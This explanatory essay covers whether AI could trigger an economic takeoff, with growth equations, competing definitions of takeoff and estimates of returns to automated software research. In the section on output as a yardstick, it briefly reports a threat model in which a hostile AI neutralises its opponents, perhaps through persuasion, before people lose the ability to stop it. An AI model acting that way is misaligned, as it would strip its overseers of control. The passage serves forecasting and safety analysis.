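# Rapid AI takeoff as accelerating productivity growth: the case for it within a few years

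## The argument in outline and the growth terms it uses

In economics, a takeoff is a period in which productivity growth keeps rising. (AI researchers also use the word for a burst of progress in AI itself.) Some economists and AI researchers think that AI could start one soon, and their argument has four steps. First, AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems. Second, AI progress speeds up, since each generation helps to build the next. Third, the improved systems spread to the design and manufacture of computer chips and other machines, and to ordinary work in offices, laboratories and factories. Fourth, output per hour of human work grows faster each year, partly because some of the extra output pays for more chips, which run more AI.

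The first half of this argument is old. In the mid-1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues point out in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI now openly plan to use their current models to develop their next ones. Economists have put Good's claim into equations and found that an explosion is not certain. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work through a series of such models and find that even complete automation of AI research may not lead to an explosion, because improvements can get harder to find faster than the researchers get better at finding them. They also model economic output separately from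 AI progress, so AI could in principle improve very fast while the wider economy hardly changed.

### Output and productivity

Output is the value of the goods and services that an economy produces in a year, measured as gross domestic product (GDP) or, for the whole world, gross world product. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise because each worker has more capital to work with (machines, buildings, software), or because the economy gets more out of the same workers and capital. Economists attribute the second kind of gain to total factor productivity (TFP), which they cannot observe directly and instead calculate as the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not account for.

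The weights in the subtraction are shares of income. The labour share is the part of all income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the part that goes to the owners of capital. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory, put the capital share at about 33 percent, which leaves roughly two thirds for labour. The shares also serve as estimates of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 percent and everything else stays the same. In a competitive economy, the elasticity of output with respect to capital equals the capital share, so 1 percent more capital raises output by about a third of a percent.

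If output grows by 3 percent in a year, capital by 3 percent and hours worked by 1 percent, labour productivity grows by about 2 percent. Capital accounts for 1 point of the growth in output (a third of 3) and labour for about 0.7 (two thirds of 1), which leaves 1.3 points for TFP.

These magnitudes have been steady for most of the industrial era, and growth theorists built their models to reflect that. Trammell and Korinek name two regularities that Nicholas Kaldor identified in 1957: output per person grows at a roughly constant rate, and labour's share of output stays roughly constant. A takeoff would break the first and, in most models, the second.

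### Higher output, faster growth and rising growth

In a takeoff, AI makes the growth rate itself keep rising. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year would be in a takeoff if AI raised its growth to 3 percent in the second year, 4 percent in the third, and so on. It would not be in a takeoff if AI delivered a single gain of 10 percent in the first year and growth then returned to 2 percent, or if growth moved to 5 percent at once and stayed there.

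| Path | Output after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Growth in year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off gain of 10% | 121 | 134 | 163 | 2% |
| Steady 5% growth | 128 | 163 | 265 | 5% |
| Growth rising by one point a year | 122 | 187 | 859 | 21% |

Without AI, output would reach 149 after twenty years. The one-off gain leaves the economy permanently richer than it would be without AI, but growing no faster. Economists call this a level effect. Only the path with rising growth is a takeoff. After five years, its output is almost the same as with the one-off gain and still below that of steady 5 percent growth. Telling the paths apart early requires looking at how the growth rate changes from year to year.

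Growth rates are easier to grasp as doubling times. Output doubles in about 35 years at 2 percent a year, in 14 years at 5 percent, in 5 years at 15 percent and in 2.6 years at 30 percent. The usual shortcut, dividing 70 by the growth rate, works well for low rates but gives doubling times that are a little too short for high ones. In *The Facts of Economic Growth*, Stanford growth economist Charles Jones reports that American GDP per person rose from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014. That is a nearly seventeen-fold increase, or a bit more than four doublings, at about 2 percent a year. At 30 percent a year, the same increase would take eleven years.

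Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential and has a constant doubling time, while in faster-than-exponential growth the doubling time shrinks. Trammell and Korinek give the example of robots that build robots and also get better at building them, so that their numbers double in the first year and triple in the second. In some cases the formula for such growth gives infinite output at a definite date, which economists call a singularity. For example, if the first doubling takes 35 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 70 years. A singularity is best read as a sign that the formula stops applying before that date, and Jones (2021) allows for this in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, noting that the supply of discoverable ideas may be finite. Growth can also be faster than exponential without a singularity, as on the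 rising path in the table, which would still transform an economy within a generation.

### The equation for research progress

Why has growth been so steady for so long? Jones's answer starts from a peculiarity of ideas. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use one spreadsheet program that somebody wrote once. So a new idea raises everyone's productivity, and income per person depends on the total stock of ideas. People find those ideas, and the more people look, the more they find. Jones writes this as

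growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the stock of ideas, which one can read as TFP, and R is research effort, for instance the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the progress; if it is smaller, some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures diminishing returns, meaning how sharply further progress gets harder as the field advances. With a β of 3, a 10 percent rise in A cuts the growth that a given group of researchers can achieve by about a quarter. After A has doubled, the same group achieves an eighth of what it once did. (Many papers write the equation with φ in place of β, where φ = 1 − β. The content is the same.)

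Growth theorists around 1990 mostly assumed that β was zero. This implies that a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing at a fixed rate forever, and that a permanent increase in their number makes growth permanently faster. Jones (1995) tested this against the record of the industrialised countries and found that the number of scientists and engineers in research had grown exponentially while growth rates had shown no clear trend, which contradicts the prediction. In a companion article, *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) changed the model to fit the data and found that long-run growth then depended on the rate of population growth.

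Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) later reported starker measurements in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They used US TFP growth by decade as the output of research. For the input, they divided spending on research and other intellectual property by the earnings of college-educated men to get an effective number of researchers. Since the 1930s that number has risen by a factor of 23, while growth per researcher has fallen by a factor of 41. Growth per researcher halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. Their estimate of β for the whole economy is 3.4, though estimates for individual fields differ enormously and the one for computer chips is far lower. Even in chips, the steady doubling of density known as Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, a figure they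 kept in the 2020 journal version.

TFP growth is an imperfect measure of what American research produces, because TFP also rises when an economy puts workers and capital to better use, and American growth draws on research done abroad. Bloom and colleagues concede both points, but mismeasurement can't easily explain why a 23-fold increase in research effort brought no acceleration in growth. Another objection is that total research effort may have risen because there are more product lines, while the number of researchers per line stayed the same. Bloom and colleagues checked this inside individual crops, medical fields and firms, and found falling research productivity nearly everywhere, including in more than 85 percent of the firms. They leave open that companies may have shifted towards "defensive" research, which protects a market position without adding much to knowledge. If so, ideas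 are getting harder to find, but more slowly than a β of 3.4 implies.

The exponent λ raises a different worry, which matters more for AI than it did for the past. In the equation, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether there are ten thousand or ten billion. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, argues that this is implausible, because researchers can only help if the work divides into useful pieces that they can do at the same time and then combine. It still says that automated research would probably produce a technological explosion.

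With λ equal to 1, the equation implies that in steady growth, A grows at the growth rate of research effort divided by β. A single doubling of the number of researchers, with no further increase, doubles the growth rate of A only temporarily. With a β of 3, growth returns to its old rate and the stock of ideas ends up about 26 percent higher than it would have been, which is called a level effect. Steady growth requires the number of researchers to keep growing, and rising growth requires it to grow faster and faster.

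### Why people do not close the loop and machines can

Before modern birth control and mass schooling, higher output may have fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use this loop to explain why world growth seems to have accelerated over recorded history, though they admit that historians' figures for the distant past are shaky. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. Women in high-income countries had 1.7 children on average between 2015 and 2020, according to figures Jones cites, below the slightly more than two that a stable population needs. Higher output still pays for better laboratories, but it no longer produces more people to work in them.

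Rich countries have also increased research effort by keeping people in school for longer and putting a larger fraction of them into research. By Jones's accounting, these changes and a better allocation of workers and capital explain more than 80 percent of American growth per person since 1950, while population growth explains only about 20 percent. None of these larger sources can last, since time in school and the share of workers in research both have upper limits. Jones calculates that if only population growth of 1 percent a year remained, living standards would grow by about 0.3 percent a year instead of 2. The theory that allows for a takeoff therefore points to slower growth without one.

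Capital already has its own feedback loop. Higher output allows more saving, which pays for more machines, which raise output. But with a capital share of a third, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only about a quarter, because machines need people to run them. Each round of the loop therefore adds less than the one before, and its effect on growth fades.

AI changes this if it can do what the people did. Labour then becomes "accumulable", Erdil and Besiroglu's term for something a country can get more of by investing, as it can with trucks. Research effort can grow in two ways, because money buys more chips to run AI researchers and better ideas make each of those researchers more capable. Suppose that a 1 percent rise in A therefore raises research effort R by k percent. With λ again equal to 1, the growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(k − β). As A rises,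 its growth rate falls if k is smaller than β, stays constant if the two are equal, which gives exponential growth, and rises if k is larger. Cunningham and colleagues call this last case self-sustaining acceleration, because AI progress speeds up without any increase in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. They add that it can hold for a while and then stop, because k and β can change.

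Jones works out one version in which people still make all the goods but machines do a share α of research tasks. With a growing population, growth explodes once α reaches β. If β were two thirds, automating two thirds of research tasks would be enough. With the whole-economy estimate of about 3, growth could never explode by this route, because a share cannot exceed 1. The case for a takeoff therefore depends heavily on fields where returns diminish more slowly, and on several feedback loops operating at once. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines a loop in which research fields speed each other up with one in which higher output funds more research. In its model, growth explodes when the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

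Jones himself raises a difficulty for all such models. Machines have been taking over parts of research for a century or more, from microscopes to computers and DNA sequencers, yet the US growth rate has not risen. He grants that nobody knows whether it would have fallen without them, and concludes that the automation explanation is at least incomplete.

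## How takeoff is defined

Economists usually look for a takeoff in the growth rate of the economy, as Jones does when he notes that a century of machines in research has not raised US growth. Many AI researchers look instead at how quickly AI systems will go from being useful to being better than people at everything. Two people using different definitions could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a takeoff has begun. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides, distinguishes the two meanings as "capabilities takeoff speed" and "impact takeoff speed".

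Answers to the two questions can lie decades apart. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, cite a large survey of AI researchers. Asked when machines would outperform humans at every task, the researchers gave a median date of 2047. Asked about the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work, they gave 2116. Some of that gap may come from the wording, since a different framing of the same question can move answers by ten to fifteen years. That still leaves more than fifty years between what the respondents thought AI would be able to do and what they thought the economy would do with it. (Language models drafted most of the RAND review, and its human authors checked the facts.)

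### Definitions based on output

The simplest economic definition of takeoff is rising productivity growth. It has no threshold, so a takeoff can be under way while growth is still at 3 or 4 percent. But productivity growth also varies from year to year and often rises after a recession, so one or two good years are weak evidence of a takeoff. Even a long run of rising growth would not show that AI caused it.

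In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, describes an economic singularity as the point where progress in computing and AI crosses some boundary, after which growth rises rapidly because improvements spread through the economy at an ever faster pace. An earlier draft (Nordhaus 2017) sets the boundary at growth above 20 percent a year. This definition is much looser than that of a mathematical singularity, since output stays finite.

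The draft also simulates the approach to a singularity. The number of workers stays constant, while computers and similar capital improve by 10 percent a year and can readily replace labour. Growth rises throughout the simulation but takes about 70 years to exceed the chart's range. By the time it passes 20 percent, about 80 percent of income goes to the owners of capital. In this simulation, takeoff defined as rising productivity growth would come well before Nordhaus's singularity.

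Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds 130 percent of its highest previous level. In ordinary times this means growth above 30 percent. The comparison with the previous peak excludes mere recovery from a disaster. If output fell from 100 to 70 and then returned to 100, the 43 percent growth in the recovery year would not count. They accept official output statistics, provided that the agencies producing them measure output at least as well as rich countries' agencies do today and include new kinds of products.

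In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that classifies takeoffs as slow or fast by the pattern of economic growth. According to AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, he calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Similarly, output should double over eight years before it doubles over two. If output doubles in one year without first doubling over four, the takeoff is fast. The test does not predict that either doubling will happen, and it does not apply to an economy whose output never doubles that quickly.

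*Explosive growth from substitution* defines an AI takeoff as explosive growth caused by AI becoming independent of human labour. Whether a takeoff is happening therefore depends on the AI sector's share of the whole economy and on the share of the sector's costs that still goes to workers, including those in the chip factories, data centres and power stations that supply it. A large AI sector that still needed many technicians would not qualify, nor would a fully automated one that produced only 1 percent of the economy's output.

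### Definitions based on what AI can do

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* popularised takeoff as a property of AI. He measures it from when AI reaches human level to when AI far surpasses people. According to AI Impacts, he calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, focuses more on the period before AI reaches human level. He measures takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, so his period ends roughly where Bostrom's begins. His best guess was that it would last about three years, and that superintelligence would follow in less than another year.

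Several words in Davidson's definition need unpacking:

- A cognitive task is anything a person could do remotely or does with the brain, so it includes the part of a plumber's job that consists of working out what is wrong. Each task counts in proportion to its economic value in 2020.
- "Readily" means that using AI for the task would be profitable, and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they gave them priority. They don't have to have made them.
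- "Automate" requires enough chips to run as many copies of the AI as it would take to replace everyone who does the task. One brilliant system that is too expensive to copy is not enough.

The 20 percent starting point corresponds to AI that could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. That is 20 percent of the amount paid for labour, which was roughly half of the world's output of about $100 trillion. Davidson admits that the choice is fairly arbitrary. At 5 percent, a single success such as self-driving vehicles might mark the start of takeoff, and by 50 percent AI might already have transformed the economy. A harder problem is that the share of tasks AI could do is difficult to measure, and new tasks keep appearing in the meantime.

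*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) changes the starting point again, defining takeoff as the period from a stage called the Automated Coder to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If nothing holds progress back, this takes 18 months, and research at the end goes ten times as fast as at the start for the same amount of computing power. These numbers follow from the model's assumptions, so they describe a scenario and are not evidence that a takeoff would take 18 months.

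Cunningham and colleagues use a threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, which needs no growth in outside inputs, rather than start and end points. The threshold concerns algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train an AI of a given ability. A 1 percent rise in efficiency must increase the amount by which efficiency improves each year by more than 1 percent, which means an elasticity above 1. The growth rate of efficiency then rises as efficiency does. With an elasticity of 1.2, for instance, doubling efficiency multiplies the yearly improvement by about 2.3, so the percentage growth rate becomes about 15 percent higher. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the much stronger case in which capabilities become infinite in finite time.

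The condition about outside inputs excludes much of what people might loosely call a takeoff. If a company buys four times as many chips and its AI then improves twice as fast, the acceleration came from extra spending. Because AI companies keep buying more chips, researchers can't observe what would happen if they stopped. They have to estimate the elasticity from other data, and Cunningham and colleagues find in a rough calculation that it is still too low. Even if the elasticity were high enough, the wider economy might not keep pace, because AI could become very good at improving algorithms without improving much at the broader range of tasks that most businesses need.

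### Two growth paths under each definition

Suppose world output grows by 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 percent in five successive years. Hours worked stay constant, so labour productivity grows at the same rates. After five years, output is 35 percent higher. Productivity growth has been rising since year 2, so this is a takeoff in the economists' simplest sense, though a careful observer would probably have waited until year 4 to say so. None of the thresholds has been reached, since growth is still below 20 percent and output is nowhere near doubling in four years.

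Whether it meets the other definitions depends on growth after year 5. Each rate in the series is the sum of the two before it. If that continues, growth in years 6 to 10 is 21, 34, 55, 89 and 144 percent. The table compares this path with one where growth rises from 2 to 4 percent in year 2 and stays there.

| Definition | 2, 3, 5, 8, 13% and so on | 2%, then 4% every year |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth keeps rising | Takeoff from year 2 | No takeoff, only one rise in year 2 |
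| Growth passes 20% a year | Year 6 | Never |
| Output 30% above its previous peak | Year 7 | Never |
| Output doubles over four years before it doubles in one | Slow takeoff, with the doublings in years 8 and 10 | Neither doubling happens |
| AI goes from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Output cannot settle it | Output cannot settle it |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Output cannot settle it | Output cannot settle it |

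On the rising path, the date of takeoff ranges from year 2 to year 10, depending on the definition. Output rises by 98 percent over years 4 to 7, just short of doubling, so only the annual figures for year 8 confirm a four-year doubling. If takeoff requires output to double within one year, it does not come until year 10, when output is already more than fifteen times its starting level.

The jump to 4 percent does not meet any definition of takeoff based on output, but it would still be a historic change, because output would double every 18 years instead of every 35.

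The two paths are very hard to distinguish early on. In year 2, the jump even looks bigger than the acceleration, with growth of 4 percent against 3. By the end of year 3, output on both paths is about 10.3 percent above its starting level. The difference becomes obvious only in year 4, when the accelerating economy grows by 8 percent and the other grows by 4 percent again.

Growth can stay above the threshold for explosive growth without continuing to accelerate. If it jumped from 2 to 35 percent and stayed there, it would be explosive every year from then on, but productivity growth would have risen only once. In a model Erdil and Besiroglu describe, technology stands still, but growth can settle at a constant rate above 30 percent because the economy can keep building cheap AI workers. At 35 percent, output would double about every 2.3 years, so the one-year doubling in Christiano's test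 would never occur.

The output figures can't establish whether either path is a takeoff under the definitions based on capabilities, because they don't measure what AI could do. AI that could perform every cognitive task might exist in year 1 of either path if regulation or slow adoption kept businesses from using it. The rising path might also have a cause other than AI, such as a new source of cheap energy.

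### The dispute over output as a yardstick

Davidson considered defining takeoff as the time annual GDP growth takes to rise from 5 to 30 percent. He decided against it because explosive growth in AI capabilities might have little effect on GDP, or affect it only much later.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo goes further in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He worries mainly about AI catastrophes, so the date he cares about is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to prevent one. AI capabilities raise output growth only after a delay. They would also cause the loss of control, but possibly through different capabilities, such as persuasion, and after a shorter delay. A hostile AI would only have to neutralise its opponents, whereas raising world output requires whole industries to adopt a technology. Kokotajlo argues that the two dates are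 so loosely related that a forecast of one is of little use in predicting the other, and he doesn't claim to know which would come first.

Kokotajlo also offers a historical parallel. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world output did not accelerate much until around 1850. Anyone who looked for signs of upheaval in output would have missed the conquests. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this parallel, and it is not clear what in it would correspond to a loss of control over AI.

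In a related exchange, he imagines US output doubling in 15 years and then again in 7. He suggests that a cautious observer would wait until the end of the second doubling to accept that a new era of growth had begun. This seems too pessimistic, because doubling in 7 years means growth of more than 10 percent a year, which modern statistics would show long before the 7 years were over. The delay between AI capabilities and output is a better reason to expect late recognition, because better statistics would not shorten it.

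People who prefer to define takeoff by output can reply that the alternatives are harder to measure well. Statistical agencies publish GDP for nearly every country by broadly similar methods, and the figures go back decades. By contrast, Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks of AI ability often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score too high for the test to distinguish them. Test questions also leak into training data, and developers tune their systems to do well on popular tests. An AI company has no comparable way to raise a country's GDP without producing something that people pay for. For similar reasons, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's takeoff tracker, *Tracking the economic singularity*, follows direct measures of economic impact rather than earlier but more speculative signs.

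Kokotajlo proposes judging how slow a takeoff is by conditions before the point of no return, including whether there are warning signs, whether the people in charge understand the risk, and how many groups have powerful AI. He accepts that these criteria are imprecise, but argues that a vague definition of the right thing is better than a precise definition of the wrong one. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expects output to accelerate before that point. Christiano thinks AI products will have far shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies can deploy one generation widely before a substantially better one exists.

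Output also has measurement problems. Nordhaus finds evidence that official figures understate growth in several sectors, with mobile phones as a clear case. He also says that rising productivity growth does not identify its cause, and the same is true of output growth. But output is the thing to be explained when the question is whether AI will make the economy grow faster and faster, and a delay of some years only postpones the answer. The same delay could make the figures useless to someone who wants a warning before AI gets out of control.

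### Why a slow takeoff can look fast

Christiano's slow takeoff is very fast by ordinary standards. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, roughly six times the recent world rate, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. He called it slow to distinguish it from a scenario in which the world looks fairly normal until one AI system suddenly pulls far ahead of everything else.

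Christiano reasons that developers can build a worse version of any powerful AI before they build the powerful one, and that the worse version would already have much of the economic effect. He regards nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He thinks the best counterargument is the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. Their brains are similar, but only humans took over the planet, so AI slightly below human level might be worth very little. Christiano finds the analogy weak because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to do science, whereas companies try to make every generation of AI as useful as they can.

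If he is right, a slow takeoff raises output growth earlier than a fast one. Suppose output first doubles within a single year in year 10. In a fast takeoff, growth might stay at 3 percent a year through year 9, so that output has risen by 30 percent by the end of that year. In a slow takeoff, growth might be 3 percent a year through year 5 and 19 percent a year in years 6 to 9, for a total rise of 132 percent. An economist who saw only these figures would probably call the slow takeoff fast and the fast one slow.

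Quite a few people dislike the term "slow takeoff". *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that newcomers will take "slow" to mean that powerful AI is far away, and proposes "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* makes a similar point by comparing takeoff to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but still very steep. Smoothness and speed are separate properties. Davidson's takeoff, from 20 to 100 percent of cognitive tasks in three years, would be both smooth and very fast.

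Economic growth can also accelerate sharply while AI output grows at a constant rate, because AI goes from a small share of the economy to a dominant one. Suppose AI systems produce 0.1 percent of world output, their output triples every year, and the rest of the economy grows by 2 percent a year. Total growth is then 2.2 percent in the first year, 2.6 in the second and 3.7 in the third, which few people would notice. In the next four years it is 7, 16, 38 and 80 percent.

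The example assumes that AI output adds to what people produce. If AI needs people to work alongside it, growth will be slower. Even without that constraint, tripling every year only just counts as a slow takeoff under Christiano's test. If the AI part grew tenfold every year, world output would double within one year after rising by only about a fifth over the previous four years, which would count as a fast takeoff.

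## Automating AI software research with the hardware held fixed

Some AI researchers argue that AI progress could speed up even if nobody bought another chip, because AI systems that took over software research would keep improving the software they run on. They call this a software intelligence explosion. Software here covers everything except the chips, including training algorithms, AI-generated training data, and ways of getting better answers by letting a model compute for longer.

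Assuming a fixed stock of chips is useful because software can change much faster than hardware. A new algorithm can run in existing data centres almost at once, whereas a chip factory takes years to build. If software can accelerate by itself, a burst of AI progress could come before the hardware industry has time to respond. In practice, companies would probably keep buying chips once AI became able to do research.

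### The loop and its threshold

Suppose a company's chips can run 10,000 copies of an AI that does research as well as a person. One copy finds an algorithm that halves the computation each copy needs. The same chips can now run 20,000 copies, all looking for the next improvement. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the research staff, but it also uses up some of the easier discoveries. Progress accelerates if the extra staff more than make up for the extra difficulty.

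Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the number of AI researchers as A × K / c. Here A is the quality of the software, K is the computing power available for running AI, and c is what it costs in computing power to run one researcher. With K and c fixed, research effort R is proportional to A. Human researchers add to the total, but a fixed number of people soon counts for little beside copies that keep doubling. Putting this into the research equation gives

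growth rate of A ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ − β)

If λ is 1, the exponent is 1 − β, so progress accelerates only if β is below 1. If λ is smaller, β has to be lower still. Researchers often combine the two numbers into r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. The condition for acceleration is then r > 1. Roughly, r is the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort put into it over the years doubles.

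If λ is 1 and β is 0.7, the growth rate of software is proportional to A^0.3, so it is 23 percent higher once A has doubled, and each doubling takes about 0.81 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 0.81 years, the third 0.66, and the tenth about eight weeks. Any number of doublings would fit into about 5.3 years. If β is instead 1.3, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the one before, and the tenth takes six and a half years.

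| β | r | Second doubling | Five doublings (32-fold) | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 0.81 years | 3.4 years | 4.7 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.3 | 0.77 | 1.23 years | 7.9 years | 30 years |

In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect r to fall below 1 as a technology nears its physical limits. Any period of acceleration would therefore be the steepening part of an S-shaped curve.

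Progress can be fast even with a β above 1, because the threshold determines whether progress speeds up, not how fast it is at the start. If automation cut the time for the first doubling to a month, software would improve 32-fold in eight months even with a β of 1.3, although each doubling would take longer than the last.

### Estimates of the returns to software research

Nobody can yet measure r for a fully automated research staff, so the available estimates come from software that people improved. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) had its best data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. It converted Stockfish's gains in playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into reductions in the computation needed to play equally well, and measured research effort by the number of tests Stockfish's developers completed each day on their main testing platform. The fit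 gave an r of 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15. That is only a little more than one standard error below the threshold for acceleration, so the data don't rule out acceleration.

A cruder method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency (55 percent a year) by the growth rate of testing (23 percent). This gives an r of 2.4, on the other side of the threshold. This method works if both series have settled into steady exponential growth, but Stockfish's had not. Its efficiency jumped in 2020, for example, when the developers added a small neural network for judging positions.

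For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had much less data. They knew roughly how fast efficiency had grown over the whole period, and they counted the authors publishing in each field. They then used Bayesian statistics, starting with a very wide range of possible values and narrowing it using these data.

| Kind of software | Efficiency doubled every | Median estimate of r | 90% interval |
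|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision (recognising images) | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers is entirely above 1. That estimate is also the least well supported. Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time from another paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much to progress as hardware had, and they took the hardware rate from Moore's law. They also warn that the results for all four fields depend on which authors one counts.

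The estimates for λ are also odd. The median is above 1 in all four fields, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. The intervals are so wide that this is probably noise from limited data. The value of λ still matters for a forecast, because progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, and the size of the difference determines how sharply progress speeds up or slows down. For Stockfish, λ is 0.39 and β is 0.48, so with automated research and fixed chips each doubling would take only about 6 percent longer than the last. Progress can therefore continue for a long time with little slowing even if r is slightly below 1.

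Erdil and colleagues used similar methods to estimate an r of only about 0.25 for total factor productivity in the United States. Software research looks far more favourable to a feedback loop than research in general, but it is much less clear whether it is favourable enough.

Anyone who applies these numbers to AI has to make two corrections. The first raises r, because better software can make each copy of an AI a better researcher as well as letting a company run more copies. The second lowers r, because people who improved software in the past also had more and more computing power for their experiments. Erdil and colleagues point out that a count of researchers can miss this contribution, in which case progress that came from computing power is attributed to the researchers and the estimate of r is too high.

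Davidson and colleagues report two attempts to allow for both effects. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Daniel Eth and Davidson, in a 2025 review of the evidence on software improvements, considered 0.5 to 2 reasonable after allowing for limited computing power for experiments. In their own rough research note, Davidson and colleagues conclude that r is around 1 or slightly higher. They put the chance that the software loop alone would accelerate progress at about 50 percent, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. That figure mostly reflects how little is known about r, since its plausible range extends well to both sides of the threshold.

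### From the threshold to a forecast

How much AI would improve depends on more than r. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from chosen ranges. Their inputs are the speed-up in software progress when AI takes over the research, the returns r, and how much more efficient software can become before it reaches a limit. They estimate about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would take place within one year.

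Fitting three years of AI progress into one year with fixed hardware would be demanding, because recent progress came from more computing power as well as better software. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months and that the computing power used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. Together that is nearly a 12-fold gain each year, or about 1,600-fold over three years. Matching the three-year gain in one year with the same chips would require software efficiency to double between ten and eleven times, about seven times its past rate.

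How hard it would be to make three years of progress in one depends on both r and the initial speed-up. With λ equal to 1 and a β of 0.7, the first doubling would have to take about eleven weeks, compared with eight months in the past, and later doublings would be faster. With a β of 1, the first doubling would have to take five weeks, and with a β of 1.3, ten days. The forecast therefore doesn't strictly require r to exceed 1, but without acceleration nearly all of the gain would have to come from the initial speed-up.

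The most efficient possible software design sets a ceiling on all such runs. If software could improve only 100-fold before reaching it, progress would stop after fewer than seven doublings, and software alone could not deliver three years of progress at any value of r. Nobody knows where the ceiling is. Davidson and Houlden's project estimated it from interviews in which people guessed how far efficiency could rise above that of the human brain, and from reviewers' comments on the results. One of the two later called these estimates especially speculative and agreed that the true uncertainty was far wider than the range in the simulation. He accepted that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. If the range also extended further down, explosions that end early would become more likely too. The 60 percent figure therefore summarises judgements, several of which are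 not based on direct measurements.

### Whether experiments need more chips

AI researchers need computing power to train trial models, which they use to find out whether an idea works. If the number of AI researchers rose a thousandfold while the chips stayed the same, there would be a thousand times as many ideas to test on the same machines. The chips used to run the researchers would also be unavailable for their experiments.

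The condition β < 1 assumes that research effort is proportional to the number of researchers, regardless of how much computing power they have. Whitfill and Wu relax this assumption by modelling research effort as a combination of computing power and labour, which can be human or artificial. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily computing power and labour can replace each other. If researchers' pay rises by 1 percent relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimises its costs will use σ percent more computing power per researcher.

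When σ is above 1, clever researchers can make up for missing experiments, and the condition for an explosion is still that β is below λ. When σ is exactly 1, β has to be below λ times labour's weight in research. If labour and computing power have equal weight and λ is 1, β has to be below 0.5, so progress would no longer accelerate in the example with a β of 0.7.

When σ is below 1, a fixed supply of computing power limits how much additional researchers can contribute. If σ is 0.5 and researchers and computing power have equal weight, doubling the number of researchers with the same chips raises effective research effort by a third, and ten times as many researchers raise it by about 82 percent. No number of researchers could more than double it. Software could then explode only if improvements got easier to find as the field advanced, which means a negative β. Whitfill and Wu consider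 this fairly implausible, since a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

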